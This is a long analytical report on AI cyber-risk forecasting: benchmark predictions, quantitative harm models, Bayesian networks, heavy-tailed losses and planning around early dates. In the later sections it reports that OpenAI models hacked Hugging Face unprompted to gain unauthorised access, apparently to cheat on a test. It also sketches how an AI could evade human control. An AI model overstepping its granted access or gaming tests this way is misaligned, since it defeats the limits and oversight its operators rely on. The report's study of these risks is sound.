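The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's own grading. In February 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its publication would take about three years (24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months). The group deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, although it also chose how to weigh the measures. By November 2026 it thought progress had sped up again, so a grade for 2026 may be quite different.

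The same scenario overestimated the general pace of progress but came close on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. A general tendency to expect fast progress therefore can't explain both results, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

The structure of the questions may explain some of the difference. A forecast about a hacking test comes true as soon as any model succeeds, with any technique and often after several attempts, so forecasters who imagine a typical model will predict too late a date. General AI requires one system to do well at nearly everything, including the skills it is slowest to acquire. Forecasters who are impressed by its strongest skills will expect it too early.

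Nobody can tell yet whether forecasts of general AI are too early or too late, because a median of 2032 or 2050 can't be scored now. The Metaculus medians moved later, largely because time passed without the event, while AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042, over its surveys. The dates in the earlier surveys may have been too late or the newest one may be too early, and nobody will know which until high-level machine intelligence arrives. Narrow forecasts can be proved wrong sooner, so forecasters can learn from them.

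### Do experts underestimate abilities and overestimate harms?

The biorisk work supports this suspicion best. The experts expected the virology result years later than it came, so they underestimated AI's ability. They also thought such abilities would make a large epidemic five times as likely. The laboratory trial then found no clear benefit for novices, and most forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Perhaps they had assumed knowledge was the main obstacle, when practical skill was a larger one.

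But the trial measured an intermediate step rather than an epidemic. It also tested novices, while the people most likely to cause a large outbreak might already have training. The evidence therefore counts against only one way that AI capabilities could lead to harm, and only for the models available during one summer.

The hacking record is even less informative about harm. RAND's forecasters gave a 4% chance of a disruptive, AI-enabled attack by a state, and none occurred. If their forecast was exactly right, there would be no such attack 96% of the time. Showing that such forecasts are too high would require many of them. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, 50 independent questions at 4% would all resolve no 13% of the time (0.96^50). It would take 74 questions, all resolving no, to bring that probability below 5%.

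Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would tell us little about which risk estimate is right. The chance of ten years without a large human-caused epidemic is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13, even though the two estimates differ fivefold.

The case that forecasters underestimated AI abilities is stronger but still rests on few forecasts. Four forecasts in the table were too late or too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, four independent forecasts would all miss in the same direction 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5^4). But these four aren't independent, because three of them depend on the same burst of progress in 2026, and one surprise about its speed could have produced all three misses.

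Selection bias adds to the problem. AISI's expectation became news because it was wrong. If Zero Energy had held until 2027, few people outside the institute would have heard about the prediction. To measure how often experts are wrong, we need a list of forecasts compiled before the results are known, so that it includes the unremarkable ones that come true.

Given this record, it is reasonable to assume that an expert's predicted date for a model passing a specific test is somewhat too late, especially if the forecast is more than a few months old. But the record doesn't justify lowering an expert's estimate of harm by any particular amount.

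## How does a capability forecast become an estimate of harm?

Knowing when AI will be able to break into well-defended networks is not enough to estimate the damage. A capability is only the first of the five stages that lead to harm, and the later ones depend on people, targets and money. Analysts usually start with a simple product:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

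"Expected" means the average over many possible years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each attack a certain kind of target five times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. Then the expected harm is

20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

If AI doubles the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success, the harm grows eightfold to $800 million, even though the damage per successful attack stays the same. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates all four factors by 50% gets about five times the correct figure (1.5^4).

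### Which factors does a capability test inform?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first attempts to connect test results with all four factors. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor for ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts' discussion shows how much a hacking test leaves out:

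| Factor | What a test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Whether the attack now takes less skill | Motives, fear of arrest, and barriers such as the one-bitcoin deposit that the ransomware group LockBit asked of new partners |
| Attempts per attacker | How quickly and cheaply AI does the work | Whether a group wants to attack more often and risk attention |
| Chance of success | Whether AI can carry out the technical steps | The victim's defences and backups |
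| Loss per success | Very little | The victim's size, its recovery costs and its policy on paying ransoms |

A test is most useful for estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds. Experts found it hardest to estimate ransom payments from hacking benchmarks, because an AI model that writes good code may be no better at negotiating.

The estimate also depends on safeguards, which can limit attackers' access to an AI model's abilities. Murray and colleagues assume full access, but suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers can get it. In the invented example, AI adds $700 million a year. If attackers had only a 25% chance of getting access, AI would add $175 million and the total would be $275 million.

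### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method:

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Small or medium-sized organisation | Deceptive emails, then altered invoices |
| One to three criminals | Organisation with sensitive data, such as a clinic or law firm | Entry with bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
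| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Syndicate of about ten | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flooding its services with traffic |
| Syndicate of about ten | Small firm | Ransomware |
| Syndicate of about ten | Large firm | Ransomware |
| Capable state hacking unit | Regional electricity distributor | Sabotage, starting from the office network |
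| Capable state hacking unit | Large electricity company serving several US states | Sabotage, starting from the office network |
| Top unit of a leading state | Major weapons manufacturer | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Each risk model divides the attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of completing the attack is a product in which each step depends on the one before:

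P(attack) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without AI. They gave attackers a 65% chance of moving through the network, a 90% chance of collecting valuable files, 90% of keeping contact with their malware and 80% of encrypting the victim's data. All four steps succeed 42% of the time. The estimate for the whole attack is 6.4%, so the remaining steps, including the first break-in, must all succeed about 15% of the time.

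They estimated the loss at about $0.8 million per successful attack. Recovery accounts for $650,000. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. With ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each, the yearly harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Some of these inputs are little more than informed guesses. Three ways of estimating how many attempts each group makes a year gave 150, 350 and 400. Murray and colleagues chose 200 and considered anything from 75 to 500 plausible.

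They also compared the result with real payments. Their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms when scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they think work in such groups. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million worldwide in 2024. The two totals are fairly close, but the comparison doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the harm.

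### From benchmark scores to dollars

To add AI to the risk models, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench is the set of capture-the-flag problems that also appears in AI 2027's hacking forecast. BountyBench is a collection of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

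The nine human experts answered this for ransomware against small firms. For each factor and each level of AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers online and revised them, a procedure called a Delphi study. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 such sets of answers.

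That was too much work to repeat for the other eight risk models, so Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The researchers could compare the simulated experts with real ones only on the small-firm ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

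The differences compound when the factors are multiplied. In some cases the human experts expected AI to increase total harm more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. The results for the other eight risk models may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the humans were closer to the truth.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which shows how uncertainty in the factors affects the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's view of one factor with an optimist's view of another. After 100,000 repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible yearly harm.

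For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers gave these most likely values:

| Quantity | With AI available in autumn 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that the first break-in succeeds | 66% | 77% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Yearly harm | $103 million | $196 million |
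| Range of yearly harm (5th to 95th percentile) | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The most likely harm nearly doubles from one column to the other. Comparing the columns is a fairer way to judge the effect of the AI of autumn 2025 than comparing $103 million with the original $102 million. The original figure is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The uncertainty is far larger than the change between the columns, since the top of the range for 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

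In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had, which lowered the average. That part of the decrease comes from the method and isn't evidence that AI makes attacks less harmful.

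The simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits against the large electricity company, but that an AI able to solve both benchmarks probably could. More attackers then chose large electricity companies, while the number of successful attacks grew more at small ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is especially important for infrastructure because no human panel estimated AI's effect on those attacks.

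### Turning a threshold into a network of probabilities

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed replacing fixed cut-offs with Bayesian networks. The nine risk models already use a simple form of these networks, but Jackson and colleagues want to include a wider range of evidence, such as test results, incident reports and the strength of defences.

Each variable in the network is a node with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second, and a table gives the probabilities for every combination of states. Here is a small network with invented numbers:

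- An AI model has a 30% chance of being able to exploit new flaws reliably.
- A model with this ability passes a certain test 90% of the time. A model without it passes 20% of the time, perhaps because it saw the answers in training.
- There is a 40% chance that infrastructure operators install patches quickly.
- The chance of an attack costing over $1 billion within a year depends on the model's ability and on patching:

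| | Quick patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the ability | 4% | 12% |
| Model lacks the ability | 1% | 3% |

If the model has the ability, the chance of such an attack is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%. If it lacks the ability, the same calculation gives 2.2%. Before anyone runs the test, the overall chance is

0.3 × 8.8% + 0.7 × 2.2% ≈ 4.2%

Suppose the model then passes the test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has the ability:

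(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

The chance of a billion-dollar attack rises to 0.66 × 8.8% + 0.34 × 2.2%, or about 6.5%. If a regulator had set the limit at 5%, the test result would put the model above it.

In the network, raising the chance of quick patching from 40% to 90% would bring the risk back down to about 3.6%, lower than before the test. If the test were less reliable, so that models without the ability passed it 60% of the time, a pass would raise the risk only to 4.8%, and the model would stay below the limit. Forecasters can also use the network to reason backwards from an attack to its probable cause. If a billion-dollar attack happened before anyone had tested the model, the probability that the model had the ability would rise from 30% to 63%.

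Real networks would need many more variables. When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a set of imagined observations. For example, an expert's estimate of 10% might count as two successes in 20 attacks. If researchers then observed six successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate would be (2 + 6) / (20 + 30), or 16%. Analysts have used Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, such as ship collisions and failures that spread through chemical plants.

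A precise output can still come from weak inputs. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and that someone has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. They suggest checking whether a network would have predicted known incidents, such as the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Even with a reliable network, people would still have to choose between a 5% and a 1% limit, because that choice depends on how much risk a society will accept. The people who would lose power or medical care usually have no say in which AI models a company releases.

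### The case for modest harm

Past cyberattacks give some reason to doubt very large estimates of harm. In *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an autumn 2025 article in Transformer, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues that the damage from these attacks has been fairly small relative to the world economy. (He is not Brendan Halstead, the AI Futures Project forecaster.) NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, was perhaps the costliest attack in history and caused about $10 billion in damage. Halstead estimates that most very large attacks caused damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

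This makes some expert forecasts look high, such as the 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. A cyberattack would have to be ten times as costly as NotPetya to meet the survey's financial threshold of $100 billion. But the question also covers deaths and harms from causes other than hacking, so we can't tell from past cyberattacks alone whether 62% is too high.

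Halstead also argues that attacking critical systems is very difficult. A cyberattack involves many kinds of task, and AI would have to do much of the work on its own in unfamiliar systems. He thinks AI able to break into the most secure systems would be close to general AI. If so, a forecast of catastrophic hacking shouldn't give a much earlier date than a forecast of general AI.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Transformer that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws, but defenders can also fix them. He imagines that within about ten years, AI could check programs for vulnerabilities as developers build them, so products would have far fewer flaws at release. He expects this to help defenders in the long run, but he called the period before then "kind of scary".

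Attackers may also choose to limit the damage. In both infrastructure scenarios that Murray and colleagues studied, a state wants to disrupt the power supply without provoking full retaliation. A better AI model would make the attack easier, but it wouldn't remove this reason for restraint.

All the views in the Transformer article predate the AI models of 2026, and some now look wrong. Schneier said the results of early attempts to have AI break into a network on its own "aren't great". Since then, two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy. Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET thought AI was far from acting without a human to give it a purpose, but OpenAI's models later attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

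Halstead's argument about the most secure systems has held up better. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, and Zero Energy had no security team. His argument from past losses has also held up, because nobody has publicly linked AI to an attack as damaging as NotPetya.

### Why past losses may be a poor guide

Past losses come from a time when attacks needed a lot of skilled labour. Even then, many smaller losses added up to far more than any single attack has cost. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI could therefore cause great harm by making ordinary crimes more common, even if it never produces another attack on the scale of NotPetya.

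Lower costs would make many more attacks profitable. In the small-firm ransomware model, a technically successful attack earns an average of $165,000 in ransom. If each attempt costs $8,000 in labour (an invented figure), criminals break even when about 5% of attempts succeed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, they would break even at about 0.1%, so they could profitably attack many victims whose defences used to make an attack unprofitable.

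This is a rough illustration, because a real attack would have other costs. More attacks could also lead to more arrests, better defences and fewer victims willing to pay. Still, the past rate of attacks would be a poor forecast if the cost of an attack fell that far.

Slow patching weakens Schneier's argument for industrial equipment. If people find flaws at a steady rate, the number waiting for a fix is roughly

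open flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to fix each one

Suppose people find four serious flaws a month in a type of software. If users install fixes within half a month, about two flaws are unfixed at any time. If the software runs a power plant, where operators can install fixes only during a shutdown and so take 18 months, about 72 are unfixed. Doubling the rate of discovery raises these figures to four and 144. AI that finds flaws helps the plant only if operators also fix them faster or use some other protection, such as disconnecting the equipment.

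There may eventually be few flaws left to find, as Schneier expects, and new equipment may be safer from the start. But industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, so the dangerous period could last much longer for a power plant than for a web browser.

It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will benefit from AI first. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their risk models because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. This may be true of utilities with small budgets and old equipment, but it is less convincing for large software companies, which can test their products with powerful AI models before criminals get access to them. Because the risk models leave out defenders' reactions, their estimates should also become less reliable further into the future.

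Attacks on infrastructure can also cause losses far beyond the original target. In the scenario with the large electricity company, attackers open circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off around a million customers. Even the smaller attack, on a regional distributor, affects hospitals, telecoms and factories. The loss per successful attack therefore depends on how many other services need the one that fails and how long they can manage without it.

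A flaw in widely used equipment can also cause many failures at once. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is almost zero. If they all depend on the same vulnerable product and one attack disables every utility, the chance is 1%. The average is 0.1 failures a year in both cases, but the risk of a national emergency is much higher in the second.

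### Why averages mislead for infrastructure

Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that most are fairly small but a few are so large that they account for much of the total. In a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the median ransom demand to firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million was $330,000, while the average was $1.7 million. Infrastructure losses should have a heavier tail than ransom demands, because failures can spread and last for days or weeks.

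A common way to describe a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. With the invented values m = $1 million and a = 1.1, half of all attacks cost less than $1.9 million. The average loss is

m × a / (a − 1) = $11 million

Only about 7% of attacks cost more than this average, and the costliest 1% cause about two-thirds of the total damage. In a record of 50 attacks, there is a 60% chance that none belongs to that costliest 1%. An average calculated from such a record would probably be much too low. The main weakness of the argument from past losses is that a few decades of cyberattacks may not include the costliest kind.

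The average is also very sensitive to the shape of the tail. Raising a from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the average from $11 million to $6 million. Telling these two values of a apart would take data on a great many attacks, so experts can reasonably disagree about the average even if they agree about typical attacks.

A correct average can still be a poor guide to preparation. A company that loses $10 million every year has the same expected yearly loss as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. The first can budget for the loss, but the second may need spare equipment, manual controls and government help. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount.

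Their own method may underestimate the largest losses. For each quantity, including loss per attack, they fit a distribution with a fixed upper limit based on the expert's answers, so the simulation can never produce a loss above that limit. This simplification is reasonable for small firms, whose losses are limited, but for a power grid it could exclude the most damaging attacks. A separate estimate of extreme losses would be more useful there.

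### How far have newer models overtaken the benchmarks?

The "current" estimates in the nine risk models were already somewhat out of date when they appeared in December 2025. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 problems that Anthropic tested. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, although it had 30 attempts at each. For the attack steps that depend on Cybench, the column for an AI that solves both benchmarks is therefore probably the better guide now.

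For BountyBench, they used o3, an older OpenAI model that had found five of the vulnerabilities. These ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. To convert this into one level of ability, they added the ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the sum of the ranks exceeded 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed most of those and solved three much harder ones.

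Murray and colleagues said that their estimate was probably too low because they lacked results for newer models. Later evidence supports this. For example, GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system should be at least as difficult as many of BountyBench's tasks, although the attacks can't show which level the model would reach on that benchmark.

Once an AI model solves both benchmarks, further improvement doesn't change the estimate of harm. A model that barely solves the hardest selected tasks gets the same estimate as one that also completes a long attack on a realistic network. The method needs harder tests, preferably with active defenders and industrial equipment, and experts would have to re-estimate what each result means for attackers. They would also need new figures for ransoms, recovery costs and the number of criminal groups, because the original figures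 are from a period when few attackers used AI.

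## Which forecast should guide which decision?

A utility deciding whether to replace an old control system needs different information from a government negotiating a treaty on advanced AI. For most defensive decisions, a forecast of a specific capability is more useful because it identifies something to defend against. Forecasts of general AI matter more when the concern is losing control of AI systems or when a decision takes many years to carry out.

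### The case for forecasting specific capabilities

Serious harm may come before general AI. Transformer gives the example of a narrow AI model that helps non-experts build a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. It also warns that a focus on general AI makes risks easy to dismiss, because people can't agree on what general AI is and it can seem far off.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions specific to AI. That category covers deception, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, accidents or AI systems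 acting against human goals. The estimate shows how worried the experts were, but it is too broad to help a utility choose which defence to build.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that general AI isn't a useful milestone. *AGI is not a milestone*, their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, contrasts it with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects and left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. They argue that no particular level of ability marks the arrival of general AI, and that its economic effects would take decades to spread as companies develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. If a company announced that it had built general AI, businesses and governments would still not know what to do differently.

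Kapoor and Narayanan also find problems with the usual definitions. "Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" describes the state of the economy as much as the AI system, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Definitions based on humanlike understanding are hard to check, because a system can pass a behavioural test without that understanding. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to raise the scores without making the system more useful.

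Hacking benchmarks have similar problems, which is why OpenAI had to rebuild ExploitBench. But forecasters of hacking ability can replace an outdated benchmark with a more convincing demonstration, such as a working exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, whereas no single demonstration could settle whether a system is general.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, suggests asking how crazy things will get, and how soon, instead of when general AI will arrive. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she argues that AI's abilities may stay uneven for a long time. Models do well when they can read everything relevant as text, such as a program's source code. They do worse when the information is scattered across outdated documents and colleagues' memories, when someone is trying to trick them, or when the work takes hands-on experience. If she is right, planners need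 to know in what order abilities will arrive and how far apart.

Her reasoning suggests that AI should learn to find software flaws fairly early, because software is text and exploits are easy to check. Learning to attack a power station should take longer, since that may involve poorly documented equipment, active defenders and a physical process. The test results so far fit this order, although few tests have covered industrial systems.

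"Crazy" has no resolution criteria, so nobody can score a forecast of it. Toner accepts that people could measure it in different ways. For example, an electricity regulator could ask when an AI-enabled attack will first cut off 100,000 customers. But that question resolves only once the harm has happened, so the regulator would also need a forecast of the abilities that make such an attack possible.

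### What a list of dangers can miss

Some risks probably depend on broad ability. Transformer accepts that losing control of AI requires general AI, though many other risks don't. To evade human control for long, an AI system would need to plan, obtain resources, deceive people and recover from setbacks. Forecasting each skill separately could miss the danger of one system having them all.

A list of dangers can also be incomplete. Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, but even a list drawn from that many sources can only include dangers someone has thought of. A list may also include an ability but not the way a model will use it. OpenAI already had thresholds for hacking ability when its models attacked Hugging Face, but a threshold for ability doesn't show whether a model will attack another company to cheat on a test.

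The Hugging Face break-in also weakens part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. On this view, people can control even a very capable system by limiting its power. At Hugging Face, however, the models used their hacking ability to get access that nobody had given them. Better isolation might have stopped them, so the distinction is still useful. But the more skilled a model is at hacking, the less its designers can rely on the limits they set.

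Automated AI research is another reason to follow general progress, because AI that improves AI could shorten every other timeline. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to runaway progress, but they think early warning is important in case they are wrong. They also note that general AI could arrive well before such self-improvement, or after it, which is a reason to forecast automated research directly, as the AI Futures Project does with its automated coder milestone.

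That forecast also needs careful resolution criteria. A critic commenting on the forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) describes a Metaculus question about AI that can design other AI systems. Some forecasters argued that existing models already met its conditions because they can write a standard program that trains a speech-recognition system. Such a program doesn't advance AI research. Useful automated research would also involve choosing good questions and judging messy results, so much of the evidence about when it will arrive would be the same as for general AI.

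### Does hacking ability rise with general ability?

If hacking ability is mostly a by-product of general progress, a forecast of that progress could warn of new hacking abilities before anyone tests for them. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports this. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for its hacking abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line and system administration work, 16.6 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved every Cybench problem on the first attempt. Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's explanation because they can't check how much hacking material the training data contained.

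Other evidence supports this. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it reported large gains in both hacking and agentic coding (programming in many steps with little supervision). On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan a complete attack, adapt and recover from failures, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3 Codex had completed none of the scenarios in an earlier test. Planning and recovery are useful in almost any long task, so general improvements probably explain part of this rise.

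AISI's tests can't fully separate the two kinds of ability either. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 progressed about as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then got stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says these results don't show whether such a model lacks a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Researchers have also measured how closely AI models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one general factor, an underlying quantity inferred from the pattern of scores, accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics,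 science and coding.

These figures probably exaggerate how closely the abilities are linked. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so two skills can look related only because developers improved both. One remedy is to estimate how much of each score a model's scale explains, subtract that and compare what remains. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis in which this adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, so the share falls from about 41% to 23%.

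Some pairs of skills may be almost unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. The paper's main set of tests included no hacking benchmark, so its results support only an indirect argument about hacking.

In direct comparisons, Astra excelled at building exploits but trailed other models on hard academic questions and barely improved at evading detection. Gains in coding and long tasks are therefore a reasonable warning that hacking ability may also have risen, but a single index of general ability can't show which hacking skill has improved or whether a model has crossed a threshold.

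### Astra as a test case

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for hacking without having to decide whether it was general AI. OpenAI had to interpret an imperfect definition of Critical, but the classification led to monitoring, restricted access and further tests.

A rule based on general AI would have been much harder to apply. In the October 2026 Cybernews survey, only about a fifth of the researchers thought general AI already existed. Before Astra, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that general AI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. If OpenAI had needed agreement on this question before restricting Astra, it might not have restricted it yet.

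But the Critical threshold gave little advance warning, because OpenAI raised the alarm only after the model existed. Astra's coding had also improved, so anyone following general progress would have had a reason to test its hacking ability early. The threshold was good for triggering action, but OpenAI still needed broader evidence to know when to test.

Some of OpenAI's response would also help against dangers outside the definition. For example, its monitoring of Astra might reveal harmful behaviour unrelated to zero-days. A forecast of one danger can therefore lead to a defence against several, which partly answers the objection that a list of named dangers is incomplete.

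### The adaptation period

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability out of malicious hands indefinitely. Training the best model gets more expensive over time, but reproducing an existing capability gets cheaper. A policy that tracks the best models can therefore concentrate on a few very large computing centres, while a policy against a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people and cheaper computers every year.

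Toner therefore suggests using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools and prepare for economic recovery after a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same general goal as reducing the harm from a capability at a given level of availability.

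Open-weight models now lag closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the lag keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time to prepare after each new closed model.

The ability may also be much cheaper to use by the end of the adaptation period. Using advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. However, DeepSeek's model did worse on the longer cyber range.

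Companies can lengthen the period by delaying access. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, and that OpenAI was preparing a similar release. Anthropic also launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This is close to Toner's plan because defenders could use the new ability before most attackers had it.

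The other way to lengthen it is to forecast the capability before any model has it. If defenders need a certain lead time to prepare, and they want to finish before open-weight models catch up, then

notice needed = lead time − lag

where the notice counts back from the date when the first closed model gets the ability. Suppose an improvement takes 18 months and the lag is seven months. Defenders then have to start 11 months before the first closed model reaches the capability. With a lag of four months, they have to start 14 months before.

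The calculation can fail in several ways. Attackers might steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt. She doubts the approach would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. The approach also doesn't cover loss of control, because an AI system acting on its own could cause harm before its abilities spread.

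### Planning around the early dates

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher lists common mistakes in thinking about timelines, including taking a single date and ignoring the uncertainty around it. *AI Risk timelines* proposes using the date by which general AI has a 10% chance of arriving as both the headline and the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. It takes this date from the 80% range of a combined forecast from several platforms. Such a range normally leaves 10% of the probability before its first date and 10% after its last. The post puts the 10% date in 2026, or possibly 2027, and concludes that the world urgently needs a treaty to stop the development of general AI.

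A small example shows why the median isn't enough. Suppose that at the start of 2027, a utility has two forecasts of when criminals will be able to attack its control system with AI. The numbers are invented, and both forecasts have a median at the end of 2034:

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Forecast B | Under 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

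Replacing the system takes three years, so the utility will finish at the end of 2029 if it starts now. Waiting three years would delay completion to the end of 2032 but save $10 million by using the old equipment for longer. Assume an expected loss of $100 million if the capability arrives before the new equipment is ready.

Under forecast A, waiting raises the chance of being unprepared from 20% to 40%. The extra expected loss is 0.20 × $100 million = $20 million, which is more than the $10 million saved by waiting, so the utility should start now. Under forecast B, the chance rises from 2% to 10%. The extra expected loss is $8 million, which is less than the $10 million saved, so the utility should wait. A report that gave only the median would not have shown this difference.

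The right probability to plan around depends on the decision, so it won't always be the example's 10%. A precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of needing it is above C/L. A $10 million precaution is worth buying against a $100 million loss if that probability is above 10%, but against a $20 million loss only if it is above 50%. Planning by the median therefore makes sense when the precaution costs about half the loss. The post is about the risk of human extinction, for which even 10% could be far too high a threshold.

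Action completed after the 10% date can still be useful. Under forecast A, the utility can't finish by the end of 2027, but starting now still protects it if the capability arrives after 2029. A well-calibrated 10% date will pass without the event nine times in ten, so officials who present it as the expected date will usually look as if they had raised a false alarm.

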